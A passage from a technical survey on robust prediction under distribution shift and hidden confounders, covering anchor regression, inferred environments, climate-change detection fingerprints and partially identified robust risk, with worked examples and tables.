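The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) needs only one noisy measurement of the hidden class. It first learns how likely each patient is to belong to each class, then fits one model per class. At a new hospital, it estimates the class proportions from the patients' predictors and reweights accordingly. The measurement must be independent of the predictors given the class. Its distribution must also differ enough between classes, which requires the measurement to have at least as many possible values as there are classes.

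For each class, there must also be some patients whose predictors place them in it with probability at least η, where η is above ½. The error in the estimated class probabilities is then at most of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is 0.125 at η = 0.9 and 2 at η = 0.6. The bound is uninformative at 0.6, since probabilities never differ by more than 1. This result does not contradict the finding that one measurement leaves the error variance unidentified, because that finding concerns the linear Gaussian model above, which has no discrete classes for the predictors to reveal.

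Reweighting can handle a large change in class proportions, such as a class that made up 1% of the training patients and makes up 90% at the new hospital. But Prashant and colleagues assume that every class at test time also occurred in training, so their guarantee doesn't cover a new type of patient, however small its share.

### Inferring environments from pooled data

Records from several hospitals sometimes lack hospital labels and any measurement of how the hospitals differed. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) proposed inferring the labels. Their method, EIIL, starts from an ordinary model and looks for the split of the data across which the model's relation to the outcome changes most. It then treats the two parts as environments and trains a model whose relation to the outcome is the same in both.

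Such a procedure cannot work in general, because pooled data do not determine which features have a stable relation to the outcome. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives an example with two binary features. In one system, X₁ causes Y and agrees with it 75% of the time, while X₂ is an effect of Y that agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In a second system, X₂ causes Y and agrees with it 85% of the time, while X₁ is an effect of Y that agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling the environments in equal parts gives the same distribution in both systems, although the stable feature is X₁ in the first and X₂ in the second. An analyst who had the environment labels could tell the two systems apart.

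EIIL was tested on images of coloured handwritten digits. When the digit's shape was the stable feature, EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy, against 14.5% for ordinary training. When colour was the stable feature, EIIL fell to 17.8%, while ordinary training reached 80.1%. Invariant risk minimization, which used the true environment labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the two cases. EIIL therefore succeeded in the first case because its assumption that the ordinary model relies on the unstable feature happened to suit the data.

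*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar example for graphs. One part of each graph is linked to the label with strength 0.2 in both environments, while another part is linked with strength 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. In the pooled data, both links have strength 0.2. Two methods that infer environments for graphs failed to recover the true environments and did worse than ordinary training.

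An additional variable can replace the labels. Lin and colleagues use such a variable to divide the data, and derive two conditions it must meet. The variable must carry no further information about the outcome once the stable features are known, and the relation between each unstable feature and the outcome must change with the variable. Anchor regression does not need the first condition, because it does not try to identify the stable features.

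Both conditions mattered in Lin and colleagues' experiments. In one task, models predicted whether people in photographs were smiling, which the researchers had correlated with gender in the training set. The lowest test accuracy was 47.6% with one additional variable, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Ordinary training also scored 47.6%, and invariant risk minimization with known gender scored 75.0%. In a second task, models classified land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Dividing the data by location gave 66.1% accuracy, and dividing it by climate gave 62.5%. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to climate itself being a predictor of land cover, which violates the first condition.

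### Assumptions in place of an anchor

When no anchor, measurement of an anchor or other additional variable is available, protection has to come from assumptions about how the outcome arises. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) assume that the outcome is a function of its causes plus noise independent of the function's value. The mean squared error of this causal function is then the same among patients with low predictions as among those with high predictions. Their method penalizes differences between the overall error and the error among patients whose predictions fall below a threshold, for every threshold. These subgroups serve as synthetic environments.

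The resulting guarantee covers changes in the proportions of high-risk and low-risk patients, as long as the distribution of outcomes given the predictors stays the same. A new prescribing policy usually changes that distribution when there is a hidden confounder, so the guarantee doesn't cover such a shift.

Protecting against a new policy would require the causal function itself. To identify it, Yang and colleagues also assume that the noise is uncorrelated with every prediction function that satisfies the constant-error pattern. This condition is untestable from a single distribution, and it fails if the predictors and outcome are jointly Gaussian and OLS differs from the causal function. The OLS residual is then independent of the predictors, so the penalty on OLS is zero and OLS remains the solution at every penalty strength. In the toy example, even the first assumption fails, because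 the confounder makes the noise in the outcome depend on X.

In a simulation that satisfies the assumptions, one predictor is a cause of the outcome and another is an effect of it. An anchor shifts the second predictor slightly, and the test environments change how that predictor responds to the outcome. Yang and colleagues' method, which ignored the anchor, had a largest test error of 4.22, compared with 6.56 for anchor regression, 13.85 for OLS and about 4.01 for the causal function. They deliberately used non-Gaussian noise. The guarantees of their method and of anchor regression do not cover changes in a mechanism, so the comparison mainly reflects how closely each method recovered the causal coefficients, with anchor regression using a weak anchor and theirs using none.

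Yang and colleagues also used the retinal-cell data on which Shen and colleagues had tested DRIG, with the same 50 test environments. When trained only on undisturbed cells, OLS had a largest error of 1.113 and the new method had one of 0.741. Anchor regression trained with all ten disturbed environments reached 0.755, and DRIG reached 0.688. These figures use the tuning values that gave the lowest test errors. For the new method on undisturbed cells, that value was the strongest penalty tried in all 20 repetitions. They have no rule for choosing the penalty strength from the training data.

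## Detecting forced climate change under uncertain natural variability

Global temperature rises and falls over decades even when nothing outside the climate system changes. Climate scientists call these fluctuations *internal variability*. A *forcing* is an outside influence on the planet's energy balance, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols (airborne particles), volcanic eruptions or changes in the sun. The resulting change in climate is the *forced response*. *Detection* means testing whether internal variability alone could explain an observed change, and *attribution* means assigning the change to particular forcings.

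Detecting forced climate change depends on climate models, which are physics-based simulations, because the observed record is too short to show how large internal variability is over several decades and always contains some forced change. But models differ in how much internal variability they simulate. Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust detection of forced warming*, compared simulations with no change in forcing from CMIP5 and CMIP6, two rounds of an international comparison of climate models. The standard deviation of 40-year trends in global mean temperature differed between models by up to a factor of ten. The observed warming of 0.76 °C from 1980 to 2019 is at least five standard deviations in a group of low-variability models but only about two in some high-variability ones. If the real climate is more variable than most models, a method tuned to those models will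 give overconfident results.

### How anchor regression applies

In the real world, the source of this shift is unobserved, because nobody can separate internal variability cleanly from the forced response. In simulations it is possible to estimate both, and Sippel and colleagues use this to construct an anchor:

1. They take several runs of the same climate model with the same forcing. The runs share a forced response but differ in their internal variability.
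2. They average global mean temperature over the runs and smooth the result. This estimate of the forced response is the target.
3. They subtract it from each run's global mean temperature and take a ten-year moving average. The remaining decadal variability is the anchor.
4. They fit anchor regression with a ridge penalty. The predictors are annual temperatures in 2,592 grid cells, and the environments are the different climate models.
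5. They apply the coefficients to observed temperature maps. This step does not require the anchor.

The fitted coefficients form a map, known as a *fingerprint*. Anchor regression with parameter γ makes the fingerprint robust to decadal variability with up to γ times its training variance, provided that the variability has the same spatial pattern as in training.

The theorem holds only approximately here. The anchor comes from the same temperatures as the predictors, so it is not strictly an external cause. It also contains error. Sippel and colleagues accept averages of as few as three runs, and a three-run average retains a third of the variance from internal variability before smoothing. Unlike in the hospital example, the target is a cause of the predictors. The theorem allows this, but the coefficients are not causal effects.

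An example with two regions shows how a fingerprint can become less sensitive to internal variability. Let F be the forced response, V the internal variability and ε₁ and ε₂ independent noise of equal variance:

X₁ = F + V + ε₁

X₂ = F + 3V + ε₂

The average of the two temperatures is F + 2V plus noise, so any increase in V causes a large error. The combination 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ keeps F and removes V, but its noise variance is five times that of the average. If the noise is small, a high γ moves the coefficients towards such a combination. The actual fingerprint also has negative coefficients in regions that vary strongly with the anchor, particularly the North Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean.

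### Forced warming when variability is larger than expected

In their first experiment, Sippel and colleagues trained fingerprints on low-variability climate models and tested them on models whose decadal variability was about twice as large. The error in estimating 40-year forced trends rose by 72% to 79% from the training models to the test models for three conventional methods (global mean temperature, the average warming pattern and ridge regression), but by only 35% to 43% for two versions of anchor regression. On the training models, anchor regression was about as accurate as the conventional methods.

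They then applied the fingerprints to observations. The table compares the simplest conventional method with the version of anchor regression that gives equal weight to accuracy and to low correlation between the errors and the anchor. Temperature trends are in °C per 40 years.

| | Global mean temperature | Anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated trend, 1980–2019 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of unforced trends, low-variability models | 0.098 | 0.072 |
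| Standard deviation of unforced trends, high-variability models | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Minimum forced share, median model | 76% | 85% |
| Minimum forced share, most variable model | about 10% | about 56% |

The anchor regression estimate ranges from 0.77 to 0.85 °C across observational data sets. The average warming pattern gives 0.82 °C and ridge regression 0.79 °C, so the choice of method hardly affects the best estimate, though it affects the uncertainty much more.

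The minimum forced share is the part of the trend that internal variability cannot explain at a confidence level of 95%. If T is the estimated trend and σ the standard deviation of unforced trends in a climate model, this share is

1 − 1.65σ/T.

The share is 85% for T = 0.8 and σ = 0.073. Anchor regression raises it by lowering σ, especially in the most variable models.

The protection was incomplete. The standard deviation of unforced trends still rose by 43% between the two groups of models, or by 28% in a version that put more weight on robustness. One likely reason for the remaining increase is that the method uses a single anchor, the decadal variability of the global mean, so its robustness set contains only one spatial pattern of variability. High-variability models also differ in their regional patterns, and raising γ does not add those patterns to the set.

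In a second experiment, Sippel and colleagues kept each climate model's patterns but doubled the standard deviation of its ten main patterns of decadal variability. This is closer to the kind of shift that the theorem describes. The observed trend remained more than two standard deviations from zero for every climate model with anchor regression, but fell below that threshold for the most variable models with global mean temperature. When the researchers tripled the variability, the trend from anchor regression still exceeded the threshold for at least 90% of the models.

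After doubling the ten main patterns of internal variability, external forcing still accounted for at least about 75% of the trend in the median model. Doubling all internal variability reduced this to about 70%, which agrees with the formula because doubling σ increases the unexplained part from 15% to 30%.

These percentages refer to all external forcing, both natural and human. Sippel and colleagues consider human influence dominant because solar forcing has declined over recent decades, but the method does not separate human from natural forcing.

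### Separating one forcing from another

Attribution requires such a separation. *A direct approach to detection and attribution of climate change* (2019) used anchor regression to predict one forcing from a climate map while reducing the influence of others. Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022) developed this approach further in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*. Their anchors are the forcings other than the target. They add no anchor for detection, which they regard as robust if climate models simulate internal variability adequately, an assumption that Sippel and colleagues had relaxed.

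The first example predicts the forcing from carbon dioxide in a single climate model, with solar forcing as the anchor. The solar constant, the amount of sunlight reaching the planet, varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in training and by 25 in the test. With γ = 100, the guarantee covers solar shifts up to ten times the root-mean-square training shift, which is more than enough for the test shift. The table lists the root-mean-square error in watts per square metre.

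| | Normal sun | Strong solar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 100) | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Anchor regression's error was 27% higher than ridge regression's when solar output stayed normal and 53% lower when it changed. In a linear system, the solar change adds to the mean squared error. On that assumption, it added about 1.63 for ridge regression and 0.21 for anchor regression, roughly an eighth as much. The effect that remains under anchor regression could come from the ridge penalty, which the theorem does not include, or from nonlinearity in the simulated climate.

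The example is a favourable test of the method. Székely and colleagues created the training data by scaling down the average temperature pattern from the simulations with strong solar changes. The larger shift in the test data therefore had almost the same direction as the training shift. In a real climate, small and large solar changes might produce different temperature patterns.

The main experiments used 102 simulations from 27 CMIP6 models, with half of the models for training and half for testing, and repeated the split 50 times. One experiment predicted greenhouse gas forcing with aerosol forcing as the anchor. Compared with ridge regression, anchor regression reduced the part of the error related to aerosols from about 0.2 to about 0.1, while the total error stayed about the same.

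Székely and colleagues then tested for attribution at a 5% significance level. The test wrongly found greenhouse gas forcing in an average of 5.0% of simulations without it, and correctly found it in 99.3% of simulations with it. But the rate of false attributions varied widely between climate models, from zero for 19 of the 27 models to about 40% for two.

In this experiment, γ was usually set to one million, the highest value available. In a similar experiment that predicted aerosol forcing, all values from 100 upwards performed almost equally well. The value of γ is therefore a poor guide to how large a shift the fingerprint can withstand.

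The experiment that predicted aerosol forcing used carbon dioxide forcing as its anchor. The prediction errors had a low correlation with the anchor but still depended on it nonlinearly, so Székely and colleagues added the square of the anchor as a second anchor. This reduced the dependence, measured by mutual information, from 0.27 to 0.14. However, it also raised the prediction error from 0.30 to 0.33 and the average rate of false attributions from 3.8% to 6.2%, and lowered the share of correct attributions from 100% to 97.7%.

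A more serious difficulty is that greenhouse gas and aerosol forcing changed together over the historical period. When the anchor and target are correlated in training, the shift direction seen there is a combined change in both. The theorem does not cover a future cut in aerosols without the usual change in greenhouse gases, because that shift is in another direction. The solar example avoids this problem because the researchers increased carbon dioxide in the same way under every solar state. Székely and colleagues mention single-forcing simulations as possible additional training data, which would help separate the two directions.

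### Several outcomes at once

So far the target has been a single number per year. Researchers may also want to predict several outcomes together, such as the forced response in each region. *Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation* (Durand, Varando and colleagues, 2024) extends anchor regression to such problems.

Let S be the second-moment matrix of all predictors and outcomes, and let S_A be the same matrix after replacing each variable by its prediction from the anchor. Durand and colleagues consider methods whose expected loss is a linear function f of S. They replace this loss by

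f(S) + (γ − 1)·f(S_A).

For one outcome and squared error, this is the ordinary anchor regression objective. With several outcomes, f is the sum of their squared errors. Shifts of the anchor that satisfy the usual bound can raise the second-moment matrix to at most S + (γ − 1)S_A. A larger matrix never reduces the sum of squared errors, so the objective equals the worst-case loss.

This argument covers both linear regression with several outcomes and reduced-rank regression, which builds the coefficients from a small number of shared patterns. It does not cover canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of predictors and outcomes with the highest correlation. Correlation is not linear in S because it divides by standard deviations. In a simulation by Durand and colleagues, canonical correlation analysis was less robust to changes in the anchor's variance.

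The theorem also includes partial least squares, which looks for combinations with the highest covariance, but linearity does not seem to be enough for the guarantee to hold in this case. Suppose X = A + ε_X and Y = A + ε_Y, where A has a mean square of 1 and the noise terms are independent. The loss is the negative covariance, −E[XY], which equals −γ under the strongest permitted shift. The robustness set also permits A to be always zero, which gives a loss of 0. The worst case is therefore 0, but the formula gives −γ. The guarantee requires a loss that cannot fall as the second-moment matrix grows, and squared error meets this condition.

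Durand and colleagues report that their estimators are effective on synthetic data and in real climate problems. Extending them to several variables could also help with precipitation, where internal variability is large. Sippel and colleagues suggest combining several climate variables for such problems.

### Errors shared by all climate models

Simulations allow a much stricter test of robustness than hospital records do, because researchers can double the variability or change the sun's output and still know the correct answer. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) also uses simulations to evaluate a different technique, dynamic mode decomposition with control, which models how the climate evolves under a known external input. The paper applies each method to one simulated run at a time, as if it were the only observed record, and compares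 the estimate with the known forced response. The spread of estimates across runs measures how sensitive a method is to internal variability.

Such tests can't reveal an error that every climate model shares, because the error is absent from the differences between models and so forms an unseen direction. Székely and colleagues kept variants of the same climate model on the same side of each split, but they acknowledge that different models may still be dependent.

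In the two-region example, suppose that all climate models put the stronger variability in the second region, but in reality X₁ = F + 2V + ε₁ and X₂ = F + V + ε₂. The combination 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ then contains an error of 2.5V, compared with 1.5V for the simple average. A higher γ makes the fingerprint more robust to the simulated pattern of variability but not to the real one.

Sippel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not improve robustness if the models collectively misrepresent the patterns of variability. They note that comparisons with observations show no fundamental error in the main patterns. However, parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean have cooled since 1980, contrary to the average simulated forced response. The fingerprint has negative coefficients in some of these areas, so cooling there raises the estimate of forced warming. This is correct if the cooling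 is natural, but if it is partly a forced response that none of the models simulate, the estimate is too high.

The effect on the estimated trend is probably small, because ridge regression and the average warming pattern give nearly the same value without an anchor. The minimum forced share of 85% is more vulnerable because its σ comes entirely from simulations, so it omits any variability that no climate model produces.

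## Test shifts in directions absent from training

The guarantees of anchor regression, DRIG and related methods do not cover shifts in directions absent from training, such as an error that every climate model shares. No algorithm could extend the guarantees to those shifts using the training data alone, because different causal systems can produce the same training data and still respond differently to a shift in a new direction.

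### Two systems with the same training data

A second predictor added to the toy example is enough to show this. Suppose the training hospitals differ in how freely they give one drug, while all of them give a second drug by the same protocol. The doses are X₁ and X₂, measured from their averages, and Y is the patient's risk score:

X₁ = A + H + ε₁

X₂ = ε₂

Y = X₁ + cX₂ + 2H + (1 − c)ε₂ + ε_Y

The noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient of the second drug is c, and ε₂ is the part of the patient's illness that the protocol responds to. In training X₂ equals ε₂, so cX₂ + (1 − c)ε₂ equals ε₂ for every c. All values of c therefore give the same joint distribution of A, X₁, X₂ and Y. If c = 1, the drug raises the risk score. If c = 0, it has no effect, and high doses only indicate sicker patients. If c = −1, it lowers the score, but the patients who receive more of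 it are ill enough that they still have higher scores.

Now a new hospital changes the protocol and raises every dose of the second drug by t. The outcome moves by ct and the prediction by b₂t, where b₂ is the model's coefficient for X₂. The second predictor then adds

(1 − b₂)² + (c − b₂)²t²

to the risk formula of the original example. The table lists this added risk for t = 2.

| Coefficient b₂ | c = 1 | c = 0 | c = −1 |
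|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

An analyst who knew c would choose b₂ = 1 in the first system, 0.2 in the second and −0.6 in the third, but the training data provide no basis for choosing among these values.

Nonlinear prediction rules have the same problem. At the new hospital, the predictors have the same distribution whether c is 0 or 1, but the outcomes differ by t. A rule that predicts well in one system is off by about t in the other, and every rule has a mean squared error of at least t²/4 in one of the two. Records of the new hospital's doses do not help. Christiansen and colleagues prove a related impossibility result, in which models that agree on the training distribution have different best predictors under intervention.

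In this example, anchor regression gives b₂ = 1 for every γ. The second dose is unrelated to the anchor, so b₂ does not affect the penalty, and the training error alone determines b₂. An analyst who compared the two ends of the path would see no change in b₂, although the causal coefficient of the second dose could be any number.

### The set of models consistent with training

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, turn this ambiguity into a measure of risk. Their model is

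X = v + η and Y = Xᵀβ + ξ,

where v is the environment's shift, β holds the causal coefficients, and the noise terms η and ξ may be correlated because of hidden confounders. For simplicity they assume that one training environment, the reference, has no shift. Shifts act only on the predictors, so the framework is narrower than anchor regression's own theorem.

Let S be the subspace that contains all directions in which the training shifts varied, in mean or in variance. Subtracting the reference environment's moments from those of environment e removes the noise:

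E_e[XY] − E₀[XY] = E_e[vvᵀ]β.

These differences determine β_S, the part of β that lies in S, and contain no information about the rest. Every vector β_S + α with α perpendicular to S fits the training data equally well if the covariance between η and ξ changes to compensate. In the example, S is the axis of the first dose, β_S is (1, 0), and α is (0, c). The term (1 − c)ε₂ makes the compensating change.

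S is a set of directions rather than variables. If the training hospitals had always raised both drugs by equal amounts, S would be the diagonal, and the data would determine only the sum of the two causal coefficients.

For a test shift inside S, the missing part of β does not matter. Such a shift moves the residual by

vᵀ(β_S + α − b) = vᵀ(β_S − b),

because v and α are perpendicular. All models consistent with training therefore assign the same risk to b under this shift, and the same b minimizes the worst-case risk in each of them. This is why anchor regression can find the best coefficients for its own robustness set without knowing the causal ones. In the example, a hospital that changes only its policy for the first drug gives the same prediction errors whatever c is.

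For other shifts the risk depends on α, so Kostin and colleagues define the *worst-case robust risk* as the largest risk over all permitted test shifts and all models consistent with training. Its minimum over b is the best guarantee that any linear predictor can have.

### The theorem term by term

The analyst first has to state how far the test shift may go. Kostin and colleagues use the bound

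E[vvᵀ] ⪯ γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ.

M_seen is a matrix of shifts inside S, such as the average squared training shift. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors outside S, one for each new direction in which the test data may move. In these directions, γ′ is the largest permitted mean squared shift. The analyst must also assume that the causal coefficients are not too large, ‖β‖ ≤ C, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The unidentified part α then has a length of at most

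C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²).

Theorem 3.1 states that the worst-case robust risk of b is

E₀[(Y − Xᵀb)²] + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM_seen(β_S − b) + γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)².

In slides on the paper, Kostin and colleagues call these terms the reference risk, the invariance term and the non-identifiability term. The reference risk is the error without shift, and the invariance term is the extra error from shifts in seen directions. These two terms together form the anchor regression objective when M_seen comes from the training averages, and both can be computed from training data.

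The third term, the non-identifiability term, is new. A new shift v changes the residual by vᵀ(α − b), and the term is the square of this change under the worst α and v. The worst α has length C_ker and points opposite to the part of b that lies in the new directions. That part has length ‖Rᵀb‖, so the difference between the two has length C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖. The worst v points along this difference and has squared length γ′.

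Suppose C_ker = 1 and γ′ = 4, so that the new shift may be up to 2 units long. A coefficient of 0.5 in the new direction gives a penalty of 4 × (1 + 0.5)² = 9, and a coefficient of 0 gives 4 × 1² = 4. These match the column for c = −1 above, apart from the reference risk's share of (1 − b₂)². The penalty of 4 is unavoidable because the outcome responds to the shift by an unknown amount, which even a model that ignores the predictor can't predict.

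### How the best achievable risk grows

The example can be solved exactly. For the first dose, the best choice is still anchor regression's coefficient. Its worst-case risk is 4.43 at γ = 5 and levels off at 5 as γ grows. The second dose adds

(1 − b₂)² + γ′(1 + |b₂|)²

when C_ker = 1. The minimum is at b₂ = (1 − γ′)/(1 + γ′) for γ′ below 1 and at b₂ = 0 from there on, where the added risk is 1 + γ′. The table gives the total worst-case risk for γ = 5.

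| γ′ | OLS | Anchor regression (γ = 5) | Best achievable | Best b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 6.44 | 5.43 | 5.23 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 9.44 | 8.43 | 6.43 | 0 |
| 4 | 21.44 | 20.43 | 9.43 | 0 |
| 25 | 105.44 | 104.43 | 30.43 | 0 |

The best achievable risk grows without bound as the shift in the unseen direction grows. Once γ′ is large enough, the risk grows linearly in γ′, and so with the square of the shift's length. This happens because the analyst doesn't know c. An analyst who knew c could choose b₂ close to c and keep the second dose's contribution below (1 − c)², however large the shift.

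For large new shifts, the best predictor ignores the new directions altogether. Kostin and colleagues describe this as abstaining, and show that it is optimal whenever γ′ is at least

(κ + 1)·‖RRᵀs‖/C_ker.

Here s is the covariance between the predictors' noise and Y − Xᵀβ_S in the reference environment, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the noise covariance. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual switch can come earlier. In the example the limit is 3, but b₂ reaches zero at γ′ = 1. If the protocol never changes, ignoring the second dose raises the risk by 1, because the model then leaves out real information about illness.

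Anchor regression keeps its advantage of about 1 over OLS at every γ′ in the table, but by γ′ = 4 this is small compared with the total risk. The worst-case risk of both methods has slope (1 + 1)² = 4 in γ′, while the best possible slope is 1. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case risk of either method grows linearly in γ′ at the rate (C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)², where b is the method's coefficient vector. For very small new shifts, anchor regression is close to optimal, as the row for γ′ = 0.25 suggests. Kostin and colleagues derive the same results for DRIG.

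Raising γ can make anchor regression worse than OLS in a new direction. If the training hospitals differ in their dosing policy but not in their antibiotic policy, a penalty on the dose makes the model rely more on the antibiotic order, which carries some of the same information about the patient's illness. Suppose the noise in the two predictors has variance 1 and correlation 0.5, each predictor has a covariance of 1 with Y − Xᵀβ_S, and the training shifts in dose have a mean square of 1. The coefficient for antibiotics is then (γ + 0.5)/(γ + 0.75), which rises from 0.86 for OLS to almost 1 at γ = 50. With C_ker = 1, the rate at which risk grows with a change in antibiotic policy increases from 3.4 to 4.0.

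### The bound on the causal coefficients

Without an upper limit C on ‖β‖, the worst-case robust risk is infinite for every b once the test data can shift in a new direction. The training data show only that C must be at least ‖β_S‖, so choosing C requires outside knowledge, such as a pharmacologist's view of how strongly a drug could act. The limit also depends on the units of measurement, since the coefficient for a dose in milligrams is a thousand times smaller than for the same dose in grams.

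An error in C affects the promised risk more than the fitted model. For large new shifts the best b₂ is zero at any positive C_ker, but the guarantee can be far off. With C_ker = 1 and a shift of 2, the second dose should add at most 5 to the risk of a model that ignores it. If c is actually −3, it adds 37. (OLS would still do worse, at 64.)

Ignoring a new direction is the best response only because the bound treats positive and negative effects alike. If the analyst knows that the second drug does not help patients and that its coefficient is at most 1, then c lies between 0 and 1. For shifts larger than 1, the best b₂ is now 0.5, the middle of that range. At a shift of 2, this choice adds 1.25 to the risk in the worst case, compared with 5 for ignoring the dose. Knowing the sign of an effect can therefore help more than a tight limit on its size, but b₂ = 0.5 is a poor choice if the assumed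 sign is wrong and c is −1.

### Experiments with seen and unseen directions

Kostin and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with 15 predictors. One of the seven training environments was the reference, and the other six had random mean shifts of length 1, so S had six dimensions. They set the length of the causal coefficient vector to 10. They deliberately made the test hard, without changing the training distributions, by pointing the vector's component outside S against the coefficients that OLS would learn from the confounded noise.

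When the test shifts stayed inside S and γ went from 0 to 10, the error of OLS increased linearly, while the errors of anchor regression and the new method, which minimizes an estimate of the worst-case robust risk, levelled off. The plotted errors were between about 0.5 and 1.25. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed γ at 40 and added shifts in two unseen directions, with γ′ between 0 and 2. The errors of all three methods then increased linearly, on a plot whose scale runs to 15. They increased much faster for OLS and anchor regression than for the new method, whose error stayed close to the theoretical lower bound. In the simulation, the researchers gave the methods the correct shift strengths, which an analyst would not have.

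The second test used the activity of 622 genes in 162,751 cells from K562, a human leukaemia line. Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that were always active in undisturbed cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly related to it. For every predictor gene, the data also included cells in which experimenters had suppressed that gene.

In each problem, the researchers trained the models three times, each time on 10,691 undisturbed cells and 20 cells with one of the three predictor genes suppressed. They then tested them on new cells, of which 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% had one of the other two predictor genes suppressed. The three training sets and four test mixtures gave 12 configurations per problem and 336 in all. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by keeping only the test cells closest to the undisturbed average, from 10% to 90% of them.

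| Share of test cells with an unseen shift | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors |
| 33%, 67% and 100% | Anchor regression and DRIG did worse than OLS; the new method did best, by a margin that grew with the share |

The mean squared errors in these plots range from about 0.1 to 0.5, and each point averages 84 fits (28 target genes times three training sets). As the shifts became stronger, the new method's error stayed fairly stable, while those of the earlier robust methods rose considerably. The comparison also included invariant causal prediction, which looks for a set of predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment.

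The reversal between the first row and the second agrees with the theory, even though suppressing a gene is not an additive shift in a linear system. How far anchor regression fell behind OLS probably depends on γ, which was set to 50 in all configurations. A γ closer to 1 would have given almost the OLS fit, reducing both the possible gain in the seen direction and the possible loss in the others. The new method used γ = 50 and C_ker = 1 and treated all directions as equally likely to shift, so it probably gave the unseen directions very little weight. The researchers did not compare it with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients in every direction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from distinguishing seen from unseen directions and how much from shrinkage in general.

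### Causal diagrams and other added assumptions

A causal diagram can replace a limit on coefficients. Research on *transportability* studies which conclusions carry over from the populations studied to a new one. It starts from a diagram of what causes what and a list of the mechanisms that may differ between populations. Sometimes the data and the diagram determine only a range of answers. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls the probability of an outcome under an intervention partially transportable if the data and the diagram confine it to an interval narrower than 0 to 1. Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is finite even without the diagram, which only has to narrow the range.

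In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) apply this idea to a classifier's risk in an unseen population. They define its worst-case error as the largest error under any model that fits both the training data and the diagram. In one example, a classifier that uses only the direct causes of the outcome has an error of 20% in every population. Another classifier is neither causal nor the best on the training data, but performs almost optimally in every population. They also show that minimizing training error alone can make the risk in the new population arbitrarily large.

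Kostin and colleagues consider this framework closely related to theirs but more demanding, because the analyst must know the diagram in advance. In the two-drug example, a diagram without an arrow from the second drug to the outcome would imply that c = 0. The training data also fit a diagram with that arrow, so the guarantee depends on the analyst's prior knowledge being correct.

Assumptions about noise can also determine c, as in the method of Yang and colleagues. If H is removed from the two-drug example, both c = 0 and c = 1 satisfy their first assumption, that the noise is independent. Their second assumption, that the noise is uncorrelated with every constant-error prediction function, rules out c = 0, because X₁ + X₂ is such a function and would be correlated with the noise if c were 0. They also combine their penalty with DRIG's to cover changes in the mix of patients as well as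 shifts in directions seen in training. On retinal-cell data, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

### Bringing a new direction into the training data

Data from new environments can replace such assumptions. If one hospital varied its protocol for the second drug, S would include that dose, and unlimited data would determine c. In a linear system, even a small variation is enough. With few patients, however, a small variation leaves c uncertain, and a large later shift in the dose magnifies the effect of any error in c.

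An environment that differs from the reference only in its averages adds at most one direction, so covering all directions for d predictors takes at least d such environments besides the reference. In the heart-rate test of DRIG, which used 31 variables and four training regions, differences in averages could span no more than three directions. Differences in variance can add others. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) has a similar requirement for systems in which perturbations shift hidden variables, where training must include at least as many linearly independent perturbations as there are hidden dimensions.

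When only a few new experiments are possible, the theorem can help researchers choose which to run. Kostin and colleagues suggest computing the least favourable α for a given predictor, then intervening in the direction that would increase the predictor's error most. For an OLS model in the two-drug example, that would mean varying the second drug, because data from another hospital with a different policy for the first drug would leave c as uncertain as before.

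## Nonlinear, distributional and neural-network versions

The guarantees described so far are for predictions of the form Xᵀb. Many clinical models are decision trees or neural networks instead, because a patient's risk need not rise in proportion to a dose or a blood value. An analyst can replace Xᵀb by any function f(X) and minimize

E[(Y − f(X))²] + (γ − 1)·E[(P_A(Y − f(X)))²],

which is the anchor regression objective written as the ordinary risk plus a penalty. The penalty needs only the residuals and the anchor, so an analyst can compute it for any model. The identity between the objective and the worst-case risk does not carry over in the same way. Its proof relied on the residual being a weighted sum of noise and shift, with the same weights at every size of shift. If f is curved, the effect of a shift also depends on where the predictors already are.

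### A curve that the penalty misses

Suppose that in the toy example very mild and very severe illness both raise the outcome:

X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + 0.8(H² − 1) + ε_Y

The noise is Gaussian, and the analyst fits f(X) = bX + c(X² − 3). The average of X² is 3 at both training hospitals, so c has no effect on the penalty. The fit gives c = 0.1 at every γ, because X² carries some information about H². For large γ, b is close to 1, and with b = 1 the objective is 6.12 whatever γ is. But if a new hospital shifts the dose by t, the risk is

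5.96 − 0.8t + 0.01(t² + 3)².

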